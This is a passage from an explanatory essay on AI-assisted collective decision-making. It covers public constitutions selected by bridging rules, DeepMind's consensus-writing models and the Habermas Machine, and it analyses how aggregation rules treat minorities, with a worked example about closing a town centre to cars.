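The experiment showed that public principles can change a model without making it less capable. It could not show what the bridging rule contributed, because the researchers did not train a third model on the statements with the most support overall. Those statements might have been nearly the same as the ones the bridging rule selected. On the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart, so there was little disagreement for the rule to bridge.

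*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves "a kind of rule by the majority". This is partly unfair, because the larger group could not get a statement in without strong support from the smaller one. But the objection does hold for minorities that the software did not find. If 5% of participants, spread evenly over the two groups, all opposed a principle, they would lower agreement in each group by only five points. If everybody else accepted the principle, it would score 0.90 and still get in.

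The rule also removed the questions that divided the public. One excluded statement put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and another put individual liberty before collective welfare. The accepted principles include instructions to choose the response that has "the most good qualities", is "most worthwhile" or is "most acceptable". Hardly anyone could disagree with these, but they give a model little help in choosing between responses.

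Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had also not yet tested how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. When OpenAI later asked the public about its own rules, it likewise focused on shared preferences.

### Statements written by a machine

Polis can only choose among statements that somebody has submitted. A language model can write new ones that combine several people's views, and researchers at DeepMind trained models to do this in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022). They worked with 3,211 people in Britain, in 746 small groups. Each person wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. One model wrote 16 possible group statements, a second predicted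 how much each member would agree with each statement, and a formula combined the predictions to choose one.

On questions that had divided a group, everyone agreed with one of the model's statements 40.8% of the time. The statements depended on whose opinions the model had received. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members rated their agreement with the result 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale.

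The formula had a setting for inequality aversion, like α in the health and transport examples, which let the researchers select for the highest average agreement, the highest Nash product or the highest rating from the least satisfied member. The choice made no reliable difference to either the average or the lowest rating. Aggregation rules may still matter. If all 16 statements were already mild compromises, the researchers were choosing among similar options under every rule, and most of the aggregation had happened when the model wrote the statements. Errors in the predictions could also have hidden a difference.

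Two years later, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a successor on 5,734 people. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. It works in four steps:

1. About five people each write an opinion in private.
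2. The machine writes candidate statements, predicts how each person would rank them, and combines the rankings with a voting rule that compares candidates in pairs.
3. The participants rank the best candidates, and each writes a critique of the winner.
4. The machine uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the participants vote again.

Participants preferred the machine's first statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators had a financial incentive to do well but were not professionals. After the critiques, participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two thirds of the time. In the first of three main samples, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not become more united.

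To see whose views the statements reflected, Tessler and colleagues used another model to place every opinion and statement on a line between agreement and disagreement. On average, the minority made up 29% of its group and had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The critiques therefore made the result mildly dissent-sensitive. In the two-camp version of the p formula, a weight of 0.29 corresponds to p = 2, the ordinary mean, and a weight of 0.36 to p of about 2.6.

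The extra weight came from people who explained what was wrong with a draft, which is closer to what Mill wanted than raising p would be. But we cannot tell from the measurement whether the machine responded to good reasons or just to complaints. The measurement also reduces each text to a position on one line, although a critic may have wanted the statement to include a new argument, not reach a different verdict. In a group of five, a minority is one or two people, so the results tell us little about how the machine would treat a minority that makes up 2% of a city.

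Participants tended to move towards the majority, even though the statements moved towards the minority. The majority side grew in 29% to 32% of discussions that began with disagreement, compared with 20% to 26% for the minority side. This may be because the majority more often had the better arguments, or because people like to agree with their group. Tessler and colleagues found no link between how many majority-leaning statements a group saw and how far its members moved, which counts against simple repetition as the cause.

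### Later criticism and larger groups

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews several objections from 2025. Volpe argues that the machine misapplies Habermas, who did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the training data, the target and the aggregation method all build in a view of what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart also describe such tools as part of a wider tendency to treat political conflict as a technical problem.

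These objections apply less to a machine that drafts statements for people to argue over than to one whose output settles the matter.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, note that developers could give minorities more weight by changing the voting rule. They warn that, with large groups, the AI mediator might produce short, bland statements with little content, and they suggest working in stages. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the mediator would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage.

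The seating would then matter as much as the groups do in Polis. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 residents oppose a plan. If two of them sat at every table, all 100 statements might support the plan with a mild reservation, and little opposition would reach the later stages. If they sat together at 20 tables, 20 statements would oppose it.

*Habermolt* (2026) addresses a different limit, the time participants spend reading, writing and coming back, by having AI representatives deliberate for them. But the critiques that raised the minority's weight would then come from a model's prediction of what people object to. Tessler and colleagues caution that such predictions may be less accurate for under-represented groups and for people who struggle to express their views.

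### When the groups want opposite things

Discussion sometimes creates agreement that was not there before. In an online citizens' assembly that the Habermas Machine's creators ran with 200 people representative of the British population, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

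For a dispute like that, a bridging rule can return a statement that both sides accept because it doesn't address the dispute. Suppose a town has equal numbers of drivers and cyclists, who vote on four statements.

| Statement | Drivers | Cyclists | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the centre to cars | 10% | 90% | 0.09 |
| Keep the centre open to cars | 90% | 10% | 0.09 |
| Close the centre to cars at weekends | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
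| The town needs good transport | 95% | 95% | 0.90 |

The winning statement is a platitude that doesn't settle the question. If an organiser allowed only statements that do, weekend closure would win. It is a real compromise that neither a simple majority vote nor the median of each group would have singled out. But half of each group still rejects it, so someone has to decide whether a score of 0.25 is enough to act on.

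If the town required a score of at least 0.723, the score of the last statement to enter the public constitution, none of the three real options would pass. The centre would stay open to cars, as the drivers wanted, so a high threshold can favour inaction as vetoes can.
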